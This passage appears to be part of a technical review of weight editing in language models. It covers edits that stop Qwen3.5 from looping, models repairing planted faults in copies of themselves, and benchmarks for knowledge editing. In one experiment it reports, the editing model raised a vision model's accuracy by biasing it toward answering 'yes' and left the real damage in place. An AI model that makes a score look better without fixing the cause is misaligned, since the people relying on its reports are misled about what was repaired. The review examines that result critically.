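Barry used this method with Astra's u and with a second direction, found without a language model's help. To find the second direction, a simple repetition detector labelled tokens in Qwen's own output as looping or productive, and Barry subtracted the average activation of the productive tokens from that of the looping ones.

| Edit | Changed weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
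|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solution took about a minute, so choosing the columns doesn't require a frontier model's reasoning. But Barry took the choice of layers and the idea of pushing against one direction from Astra, so the program replaces only the longest part of Astra's search.

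Astra's choice of texts may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues found that short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Yang and colleagues made the same kind of edit using a direction from Qwen's own looping and productive passages, and it reached only 27.4 percent on MATH-500. Barry's last row suggests that this disadvantage can be reduced, since a direction from real output reached 47.8 percent once the linear program had chosen v.

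Barry's account and that of Wang and colleagues complement each other, since one explains how to choose the strength of a push and the other explains what the push is. A further result suggests that models often end up steering when they write weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited weaker ones to perform a task. In most runs, they wrote in the vector that a prompt with examples of the task would have produced. The paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". Finished runs did about as well as fine-tuning, helped by what the editing models already knew about the task.

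### The unedited model with thinking turned off

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5-0.8B answers without thinking mode by default. The article cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent on MATH-500 with thinking off. If that is right, the comparison with 7.9 percent greatly exaggerates what the edit achieved.

Yang and colleagues confirm the report. With thinking off and the same limit of 32,768 tokens, they measured 48.6 percent. This result achieves 93 percent of the gain they found for the edit, without changing any weights. The figure depends on the settings. It fell to 43.3 percent with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and Syed measured 41.0 percent when the model always chose its most probable next token.

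They then tested whether the edit let the model solve problems that the unedited model could not. On 426 of the 500 problems, the unedited model hit the limit in all four attempts. They collected 32 more answers from it to each of these problems, under eight settings that don't change the weights, such as turning thinking off, raising the temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random), or forcing an answer after 8,192 tokens. The unedited model solved 325 of the 426 at least once. Those 325 problems accounted for 97.7 percent of the edited model's 747 correct answers to the 426 problems.

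This left 101 problems that the unedited model had not solved. The edited model solved 36 of them when given 32 attempts at each. But the unedited model with thinking off solved 55 when given another 32 attempts at each, so the 36 are not evidence of a new ability. However, the test has limited sensitivity. Yang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on a larger model's solutions, which should have taught it something, but the test didn't detect a new ability in that copy on MATH-500. It did on GSM8K, where the edited model again solved fewer of the unsolved problems than the unedited model with thinking off.

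The edit does improve the chance that a single answer is right. On questions that both models finished, the edited model was right 77.5 percent of the time and the unedited model with thinking off was right 65.2 percent of the time. Compared with settings that keep thinking on, the edited model finished more answers but was no more accurate on those that both finished. Its answers are also long. On MATH-500, a majority vote over four short attempts by the unedited model with thinking off scored 56.1 percent and used fewer tokens than one answer from the edited model, which scored 51.7 percent. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the edited model still scored 5.5 points higher than the majority vote.

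Takehi and colleagues wrote that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. Their test on Gemma 3 is consistent with this. Gemma rarely loops, and the best of Astra's edits raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. This is only one comparison, and Gemma may have improved little for other reasons, but Hu and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.5-9B. That model scores 97.70 percent on MATH-500 unedited, and the best edited version Astra found scored 97.35. Across all tasks and both model sizes, Astra kept the original weights in six of 16 searches.

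*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) tested five ways to improve the spatial reasoning of a public patched model, apparently the one from MIT, and none worked. Astra changed 85,519 weights, and the edited model scored 31 out of 128 on one test and 65 out of 200 on another. The patched model had scored 34 and 69 before the edit, and it scored 26 and 67 after a random change of matching size.

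### A constant push in the first three layers

Maier had noted that Takehi and colleagues did not compare their edit with ways of stopping loops that take fewer resources. Syed made one such comparison, using gradients. Syed had the model answer training problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them as examples of thinking that ends. Syed then found the weights with the largest gradients on these examples and trained only those. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, where the unedited model scores 15.4 percent.

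| Trained weights | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Where the edit is made matters a great deal when it changes 1,398 weights, but hardly matters when it changes 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed. Wang and Veitch's trained edits for truthfulness had likewise often succeeded at random places. For this behaviour, an edit to 0.016 percent of a model is not small, even though it sounds precise.

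Of the 1,398 weights selected by gradient, 888 were in just four columns of the attention output matrices in layers 0, 1 and 2. Each column is multiplied by one activation, and these four activations barely change from token to token. The one in layer 2 averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so adding a vector d to its column adds about −2.7d to the residual stream at every token, whatever the text. Many networks have bias terms for such constant additions, like b₁ and b₂ in the MLP formula, but Qwen3.5-0.8B has none. Syed concluded that training had created the equivalent of a bias term by using activations that were already nearly constant.

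To test this, Syed trained an edit in those four columns alone, computed the three constant vectors that should have the same effect, and added them to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8 percent with the vectors, 42.7 percent with the edit, and 11.5 percent with neither. This is good evidence that adding constant vectors is enough to produce the improvement, although the model finished thinking in only 57 answers with the vectors, compared with 69 with the edit. The result doesn't fully explain the 1,398-weight edit, because the 510 weights outside the four columns did better on their own than the 888 inside them, and Syed did not test how those 510 work.

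These edits act in different layers from Astra's, and their vectors are almost perpendicular to u. They also make the model behave differently. Astra's edit scores higher with the full limit of 32,768 tokens, but half of the model's answers then take about 23,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,096, Astra's edit scores 6.7 percent and Syed's edit of 1,398 weights scores 39.5 percent. The model often doesn't finish with Astra's edit, though its finished answers are usually right, while with Syed's it usually finishes and about half of its finished answers are right.

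Syed then added the 139,750-weight edit to Astra's at different strengths. An answer counts here only if it is finished and correct.

| Edit | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Syed's at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Both at full strength | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Astra's, with Syed's at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
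| Astra's, with Syed's at quarter strength | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |

The ten-point gain from combining the two edits suggests that they act on different parts of the problem, since two versions of the same repair should have added little to each other. Syed tentatively proposes that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while a weakened constant push makes the model stop once it is done. The token counts fit the claim about stopping, but the claim about reasoning goes beyond the evidence, given what Yang and colleagues found about answers that finish. Syed also chose the best strength using the test problems themselves, though the weaker setting beat Astra's edit too.

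The combined edit scores above the 56.1 percent that Yang and colleagues got in their audit by voting with thinking off, and it uses fewer tokens per problem. Their runs and Syed's differ by a few points even for the same edit, but probably not by enough to explain the higher score. The audit leaves open whether the combined edit's extra correct answers are to problems that the unedited model can already solve, and nobody has checked this yet.

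### Why the model loops

Takehi and colleagues write that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights" that causes the loops. This implies that the cause is in a particular place, but the comparison edits are evidence against that. Changing layers 0 to 2, layers 15 and 19, or layer 23 alone can stop many of the loops. When Yang and colleagues gave the same task to two other frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both found edits that differed from these, worth 35.1 and 25.7 points. So layers 15 and 19 are a good place to intervene, but the faulty weights, if there are any, may be elsewhere.

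Astra's own tests also fit poorly with the idea that those columns are at fault. If the loops came from what the columns write along u, then removing it, with α = 1, should have fixed them. Removing it brought accuracy to 33 percent, but reversing it raised accuracy further, to 48 percent at α = 3. The reversal seems more likely to be counteracting a tendency from elsewhere in the model, perhaps from other layers that also write along u.

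The role of u is uncertain. When Syed fed looping text to the model with the four-column edit, the residual stream's cosine with u at layer 15 was 0.206, close to the unedited model's 0.214. Astra's edit lowered it to 0.065. Both edits stop loops, so an edit can work without moving the residual stream much away from u on looping text. The direction may mainly indicate that the text is repeating. The control claim still holds, because it requires only that pushing against u changes what the model writes next.

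Syed's measurements suggest that the unedited model can usually recognize when an argument is finished but has trouble getting to that point. When Syed gave it the reasoning that the edited model had completed, in 94 percent of cases it too assigned a probability above one half to ending the thinking where the edited model had. The edit therefore seems to help by changing the reasoning that leads to the end.

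None of this explains how training produced the tendency to loop. Syed cites work by Pipis and colleagues that traces loops in reasoning models to errors in learning, which a higher temperature only partly hides. The results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with that. The unedited model finished 7.1 percent of its MATH-500 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and 18.0 percent at 1.0. The share was 69.1 percent with Astra's edit and 85.9 percent with thinking off.

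## A model repairs a copy of itself with a known fault

Nobody knows why Qwen3.5-0.8B loops, so we can't check whether Astra's edit addressed the cause. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead created a fault with a known cause by overwriting part of one matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with random numbers. They then asked the undamaged model to find and repair the damage. They also asked the model to improve its own undamaged weights, where the cause of its failures is unknown.

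They call it self-rewriting when a model changes its own weights by writing code that edits them, without gradients or training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method in which a model produces "self-edits", but these consist of training data and settings for fine-tuning, which then changes the weights. In the experiments of Takehi and colleagues, Astra directly edited the weights of a much weaker model rather than its own.

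When an edit doesn't fix a natural failure, either the editor did a poor job or the failure has no cause in the weights that an edit could remove. Planting the fault deliberately rules out the second explanation, because an edit that undoes it certainly exists.

### Eight rows of random numbers

Fan and colleagues damaged Qwen3.5-27B by replacing eight neighbouring rows of the MLP output matrix W₂ in layer 30 of 64, a total of 139,264 weights. Each row of W₂ produces one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so the damage affected eight coordinates at every token.

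They chose the strength of the noise by trying three levels on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each.

| Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the matrix's own | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No noise | 69.8% |
| 20 times | 70.8% |
| 60 times | 66.7% |
| 200 times | 0.0% |

The weaker noise erased the original contents of the eight rows as completely as the strongest noise did, but the model still solved about as many problems as before. So the copy failed because the rows added such large values to the residual stream, and losing their original contents mattered little. Making the numbers in the rows small again was enough to repair the copy.

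Fan and colleagues used the strongest noise. They told the model only that the copy contained some corrupted values, like those a memory or hardware fault might produce. The model reasoned with its undamaged weights and took all its measurements from the damaged copy. It could run Python code and request 20 forward passes, which either returned activations or answered practice problems. In a paired test, the copy answered the same problems with and without the current edit, using the same random seeds. The model could have opened the original weights on disk, but Fan and colleagues read its code and found that it never did.

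### From the early layers to layer 30

The damaged copy got all 64 of its first practice problems wrong. In 29.7 percent of its answers, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the rest ended in broken text.

The model read the copy's activations, saw them grow from about 0.5 in layer 0 to about 225 in layer 63, and guessed that the earliest layers were corrupted. The growth was weak evidence, because every layer adds to the residual stream in a healthy model too. The model's first edits were based on this guess and failed. After one of them, the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 31.2 to 68.8 percent.

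For the output matrices of the MLPs and of most attention layers, the model then divided the largest weight by the median weight, ignoring signs. The ratio was 1,397 for the MLP matrix in layer 30 and at most 162.3 for the others. The model identified layer 30 as extreme, but it also wrote that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers".

It first limited the weights in this matrix and in layer 0 to five times the median, which made more answers run out of tokens. It then tried a gentler limit. With m as the median magnitude in a matrix, the rule was:

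w → w if |w| ≤ 15m, otherwise 15m with the sign of w

The model applied this rule to the matrix in layer 30 and to 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10, and the copy began to solve problems. The model also reset some gating parameters, but undid that change when the copy did worse on the next test. In the last test, the copy solved 26.7 percent of the problems with the edit and none without it, so the model submitted the edit.

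### One matrix out of twenty

Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this edit separately on 200 new problems.

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| With the 19 matrices in layers 0 to 10 changed | 0.5% |
| With all 20 matrices changed | 33.0% |
| With only the layer 30 matrix changed | 55.0% |
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |

The model correctly located the damage in the layer 30 matrix, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. Those extra changes didn't help, and they seem to have lowered the copy's score by 22 percentage points, probably because healthy matrices also contain some very large weights that the model needs. With only the layer 30 matrix changed, the copy did nearly as well as the undamaged model. It failed 22 problems that the undamaged model solved and solved 15 that the undamaged model failed, a difference that could easily be chance.

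The 19 matrices serve as a comparison edit because the model applied the same rule to them, and the right answer is known here. The result strongly supports the claim that the fault was in layer 30. It doesn't show that layer 30 was the only place where a repair could work. An edit that made later layers ignore the eight corrupted coordinates might also have helped, but Fan and colleagues did not try one.

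The repair also restored none of the original values in the eight rows. Nearly all the random numbers there exceeded the limit, so the rule set most of them to 0.108 or −0.108. The repaired rows were no more similar to the original ones than the noise had been (a cosine of 0.002). But their typical size was now only about ten times the matrix's standard deviation. The weakest noise in the earlier test was twice that size and had done no measurable harm.

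The model had found and tested its edit using only written mathematics problems. On 600 problems with images, the full edit raised the copy's accuracy from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the undamaged model. This is good evidence that the edit acted on the fault and wasn't just fitted to the problems used to find it.

### Editing weights with no known fault

The undamaged 27B model has a milder form of the smaller Qwen's problem. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it ran out of tokens before finishing 35.2 percent of 256 practice problems, but nearly all the answers it finished were right.

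The model first tried to fix the looping by comparing activations from an answer that looped with those from an answer that finished. In the loop, the activations returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. The model took the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction of the loop and removed half of it from ten matrices. This edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

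For a second attempt, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which let the model run more tests. The model first edited layers 56 and 48, where finished and unfinished answers differed strongly, but these edits mostly made things worse. It then moved to layer 8, averaged the activations over 20 answers of each kind, and took the direction u from one average to the other. It applied Astra's formula, with α = 0.05, to every column of the two matrices through which that layer writes to the residual stream.

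Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and the full limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent (p = 0.038).

They next ran eight sessions, and this time the model saw the result of a test on 256 reserved problems before deciding whether to submit an edit. It submitted nothing in five sessions. In three of these it had already rejected every edit it tried, and in the other two the test showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table shows the three edits it submitted, with changes in percentage points.

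| Session | Edit | Change in the check | Change on new problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a bias by 3.0 in seven linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Subtract five times the component along a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Raise the same bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one, and this summary fades over time. The bias in sessions 1 and 8 helps set how quickly it fades. According to the model's explanation, a higher bias makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

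Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the one before, so the model was not building on its earlier improvements. Fan and colleagues write that each edit improved on the last, but three unrelated attempts would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

The edits in layer 8, in layer 63 and in 48 layers at once all reduced the same failure. Many parts of a model can affect whether it finishes an answer, and if most finished answers are right, any edit that makes finishing a little more likely will raise accuracy. The session 8 edit lowered the share of unfinished answers from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, and the session 2 edit lowered it to 28.8 percent. Both drops are only slightly larger than the gains in accuracy, which fits this explanation. The smaller Qwen had shown the same pattern, and Barry found that a steering vector could also reduce its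 loops.

These results support the control claim for the edits from sessions 2 and 8, but they are weak evidence about what causes the unfinished answers. The bias may be too low, or something else may keep the model reasoning, and a faster-fading summary happens to counteract it. The edits may also act on separate causes, or on different steps of one process. Combining the edits, as Syed did with the smaller model, could help distinguish these possibilities.

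### Results by model size

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller Qwen3.5 models. Each model tried to repair a damaged copy of itself and to improve its own weights. The researchers built the damaged copies the same way, with the fault at about the same relative depth.

| Model | Undamaged accuracy | Damaged copy | After the repair attempt | Edit of its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
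| 2B | 9.0% | 0.0% | No edit | No edit |
| 4B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Solved nothing, withdrawn |
| 9B | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Fell from 47.5% to 0.0% |
| 27B | 58.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% | Gained up to 6.6 points |

The 2B model never read a weight in the damaged copy, because 99 percent of its code runs failed. The 4B model placed the fault in layer 21 when it was in layer 15, after misreading an overflow in its own calculations. The 9B model printed the standard deviation of the weights in every MLP output matrix. The damaged matrix had a value of 0.0985 and no other exceeded 0.0124, which was enough to locate the fault, but the model didn't comment on the difference or use it.

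Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The pattern is clear in these experiments, but each size had only one repair session. Each model also repaired a copy of its own size, so the results don't show whether larger models are better editors or just easier to repair. Asking the 27B model to repair the damaged 4B copy would separate these explanations. The comparison of models editing their own weights was less even. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model withdrew its edit too. It submitted edits only in sessions with tests that took fewer resources to run, and the smaller models did not get those tests.

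### How much a planted fault resembles a natural one

The planted fault was easy to see because the noise was strong. At a tenth of the strength, the largest weight in the damaged matrix would have been about 140 times the median, which is less than the ratio of 162.3 in one of the undamaged matrices. But noise of that strength had done no harm in the test on easy problems. The repair experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that break a model without producing unusually large weights.

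A simple script might also have found this fault. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) overwrote rows with noise in vision models. A script that sets rows with unusually large norms to zero recovered between 94 and 100 percent of the lost score. The damage to the 27B model's copy had made the norm of the eight rows more than 200 times as large, so such a script would probably have picked them out. Li and colleagues don't claim this, since the models are different, but they point out that Fan and colleagues should have made the comparison. Someone would still have had to know the kind of fault to write the script, whereas the 27B model identified it without being told.

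Li and colleagues also planted faults more like those engineers meet when they move a vision model to a new system, such as colour channels in the wrong order or flipped image filters. In most rounds they did not tell the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, whether anything was wrong. It repaired 123 of 162 damaged models and left all 21 undamaged ones alone. The repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 cases where the agent's diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. So for these faults a successful edit is good evidence for the explanation behind it, probably because each fault has a specific inverse that is hard to write without knowing the fault. The agent did worse when one fault masked another, when the channels were in a random order, and, in one type of model, when a fault lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

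Even a less conspicuous planted fault can leave a trace that a natural one would not. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, planted several faults in two small models that answer questions about images, and asked GPT-6 Astra to repair them. The original weights had 16-bit precision, so when stored as 32-bit numbers their last 16 bits were all zero. Aluguvelly computed most of the faults in 32-bit arithmetic, which left nonzero values in those bits only in the damaged weights. Astra used this difference to find the damage. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. Rounding did not change the damaged models' answers, but Astra could no longer repair them.

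| Model | Damaged | After repair | After repair, with rounded weights | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 38.5% | 83.9% | 38.8% | 83.3% |
| LFM2-VL-450M | 55.5% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 75.0% |

(For LFM2-VL, the rounded runs started from 53.8 percent because Aluguvelly left out two that had received no scores.) The 27B model didn't have this clue, because Fan and colleagues stored the damaged matrix in the same 16-bit format as the rest, but the size of the noise was an equally artificial clue.

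A real hardware fault might look much like the known fault in the copy, because one flipped bit can make a weight enormous. A tendency to loop, by contrast, comes from training, along with everything else the model does, so it need not be concentrated in one matrix or leave any unusual weights. There may also be no earlier version of the model that lacks this tendency and could be used to check a repair.

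Aluguvelly's experiments also show that accuracy can be misleading when the cause is unknown. The planted faults included some rows with reversed signs. Astra never corrected them, but SmolVLM's accuracy returned to its original level. In one session on the rounded LFM2-VL, Astra left the damage in place and multiplied the model's input vectors for "yes" by 1.15. The damaged model had answered "no" to 94 of 96 questions. It now answered "yes" to 62 of them, and its accuracy rose by 8.3 points.

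## Changing one fact and asking what follows from it

After an edit, a model can answer "Rome" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, while its other answers about the tower stay the same. If the edit changed what the model knows, connected answers should change too. The tower's country should now be Italy, the nearest river should be the Tiber instead of the Seine, and a list of Paris landmarks should no longer include the tower.

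### Six tests for one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned such questions into a benchmark called RippleEdits. It has six kinds of test, and five of them fit the Eiffel Tower edit:

| Test | Question after the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
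| Compositionality I | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron |

The remaining test, preservation, applies when a subject can have several objects. After an edit that gives the musician Prince another sibling, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling.

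The edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew, so a model that couldn't name the river in Rome would not lose points on the river question.

Across models and groups of facts, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent. Cohen and colleagues compared these weight edits with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA-7B. For popular subjects on LLaMA, ROME scored 22.0 percent on logical generalization and the prompt scored 57.2. But on compositionality I with recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0 percent with the prompt and 54.3 with ROME.

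Some of the prompt's advantage requires no inference, because in compositionality II and subject aliasing the correct answer is the new object, which the model can copy from the prompt. But a prompt that only places the tower in Rome doesn't contain "Italy" or "the Tiber". When the unedited model gives these answers correctly, it can evidently work out the consequence, and the weight edit has failed to supply the fact in a form the model can use.

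Popular subjects were especially hard to edit. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because changing a fact about a well-known subject affects more related facts.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each combination of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of them, avoided answering in 45 percent, with phrases such as "a mystery", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5 percent. In most of these failures, then, the edit disrupted the old answer without producing the right one. A model that fails the river question after a ROME edit, for example, will often name neither the Seine nor the Tiber.

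### Chains of facts

The river question combines two facts: which city the tower is in, and which river runs through that city. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such chains, with two to four facts each. In one example, the edits change the creator of the film WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

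Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model got any of them right. The scores are percentages.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
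| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

On a second set, made from real changes such as new heads of government, ROME's edits succeeded in every case, but the model answered only 0.3 percent of the chained questions. Having the model write out its reasoning raised this to 11.3 percent, probably because it first writes the new intermediate answer, such as "Rome", and can then use that word to recall the river. Zhong and colleagues also tried storing the edits as sentences outside the model and checking each step against them. With GPT-J, this method reached 38.9 percent, close to the unedited model's score on the original questions.

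Without written steps, the model has to form some internal version of "Rome" while it processes "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", early enough for later layers to find the river. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) looked for the components behind such answers in GPT-2 Large, using 100 two-step questions. Among the early layers, MLP layers 0 to 10 mattered most. It also found a separate cluster of MLP activity around layers 17 to 22, which may carry out the second step. An edit to the early layers changes the first step, but the second step works only if it can use the result.

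*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this directly on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 213 questions that, like the river question, never had the newly written object as their answer. The unedited models, using their original facts, answered 51 to 54 percent of the questions correctly. After fine-tuning on a new first fact, they answered about 30 percent correctly, and adding practice questions that call for reasoning, a method called CaKE, made almost no difference.

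Shi then looked at the activation at the end of the phrase that stands for the intermediate answer, which Shi calls the bridge. In the tower example, the phrase is "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". For comparison, Shi recorded the unedited model's activation for the new entity in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Rome". In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second step finishes using the bridge, the activation after fine-tuning was closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62 percent of questions. The model could therefore answer "Rome" but still look up the river using an activation closer to the one for Paris.

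Replacing that one activation with the one from the neutral sentence raised accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the editing method, to 54 or 55 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. This is good evidence that the second step still works after fine-tuning and that the problem is in the bridge.

Shi built the repair into an editing method, LEGIBLE, by adding this term to the usual training objective:

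‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's activation at the end of a phrase such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and e is the unedited model's activation for "Rome" in the neutral sentence. Another term keeps the activations for other subjects unchanged. The edited models answered 71, 62 and 63 percent of the 213 questions correctly, more than they had with their original facts. They did just as well on questions whose wording for the bridge had not appeared in training, so LEGIBLE had not merely fitted a few phrases.

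### Asking from the other end

Edits do worst on questions that start from the city, such as one about the landmarks of Paris. A ROME edit, for example, takes effect through the key for "Eiffel Tower". When the model processes "The most famous landmark in Paris is the", it hasn't yet produced the tower's name, so the edit may have no key to act on. The model then writes "Eiffel Tower" as before.

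Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured the problem with a benchmark called BAKE. If an edit makes the model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", the model should also answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. Where a reversed question has many right answers, as with a city's landmarks, they ask a yes-or-no question instead. The table gives results in percent for Llama 3 8B on relations that allow both kinds of question. AlphaEdit is a later method related to MEMIT, WISE adds a side memory, and IKE puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt.

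| Editor | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The yes-or-no scores look better, but an edit that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would also raise them. For most editing methods, the probability of the desired reverse answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the original answer barely changed.

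Ordinary training has the same weakness. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model could therefore have learned that the tower is in Paris and that Paris has the tower as separate facts, from different sentences, and editing one would not change the other. Predicting text from left to right is only part of the cause. Diffusion language models fill in masked words in any order, but according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an update fitted to the forward question may still not work on the reversed one. To fix this, the paper proposes building keys from both sides of the statement.

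### Predicting which other answers will move

An edit also changes answers that should have stayed the same. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, call these unintended changes ripple effects too, although they are the opposite of the consequences that RippleEdits looks for. Their method, CLaRE, predicts them before anyone edits the model. For each fact it takes the residual stream vector at the subject's last token, at a layer about a third of the way through the model. The score for two facts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

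CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE on three models with five editors from the ROME family, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. They edited one fact in each pair, then measured how far the edit moved the model's output scores for the other fact and how much it changed the probability of the original answer. The rank correlation between CLaRE and these changes was between 0.70 and 0.92. Answers hardly changed when the CLaRE score was below about 0.7. GradSim, an earlier predictor from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), compares the gradients for the two facts. Its correlations on the same pairs were between 0.31 and 0.69.

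These correlations may be somewhat high. Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. ROME's formula also gives reason to expect some correlation, since facts with similar vectors are likely to have overlapping keys.

CLaRE is still useful for deciding what to check after an edit. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the other facts in a collection of 11,427. Most links in one large cluster joined facts about different subjects, so a test limited to the edited subject would miss them. But a high score indicates only a risk that editing one fact will change the other, and the change may not happen. The capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88 in GPT2-XL, yet changing Denmark's capital to London barely affected the model's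 answer of "Stockholm" for Sweden.

In the Eiffel Tower example, CLaRE might predict that the answer about the Louvre will change. It can't predict whether the answer about the river will change from the Seine to the Tiber, because it measures how much an answer is likely to change, not what the new answer will be.

### When the model rejects the new fact

Models that write out their reasoning add a complication, because they may consider the new fact and reject it. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In one case, Vision-R1 received a photograph of the Central Library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and an edited fact naming the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model identified the library correctly, noted the contradiction and rejected the edit.

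Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the answer matched it and the written reasoning relied on it, as judged by another model. When the prompt contained the edited fact, Vision-R1 succeeded in 57.2 percent of cases if the image was compatible with the edit and in 10.8 percent if it wasn't. The older LLaVA-1.5, which writes no reasoning, fell only from 99.7 to 92.3 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to models that can reason against the edit. Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in reasoning of this kind, fell from 23.7 to 6.1 percent.

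Editing the weights caused a different failure. After fine-tuning, Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning and answer in the required format. A common way of scoring edits hid both problems, giving scores near 100 percent. It feeds the model the target answer token by token and checks each prediction, so the model never writes any reasoning.

Huang and colleagues' own method, also called CRANE, retrieves the edited fact and gives it to a model they trained to follow such facts even when the image contradicts them. It succeeded in 96.9 percent of conflicting cases. On conflicting questions with several steps, the model used the edited fact just as often but gave the right final answer only 40.8 percent of the time.

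Whether Vision-R1 made a mistake is also debatable. The photograph was good evidence that the edited fact was false, and a person might well have relied on it too.
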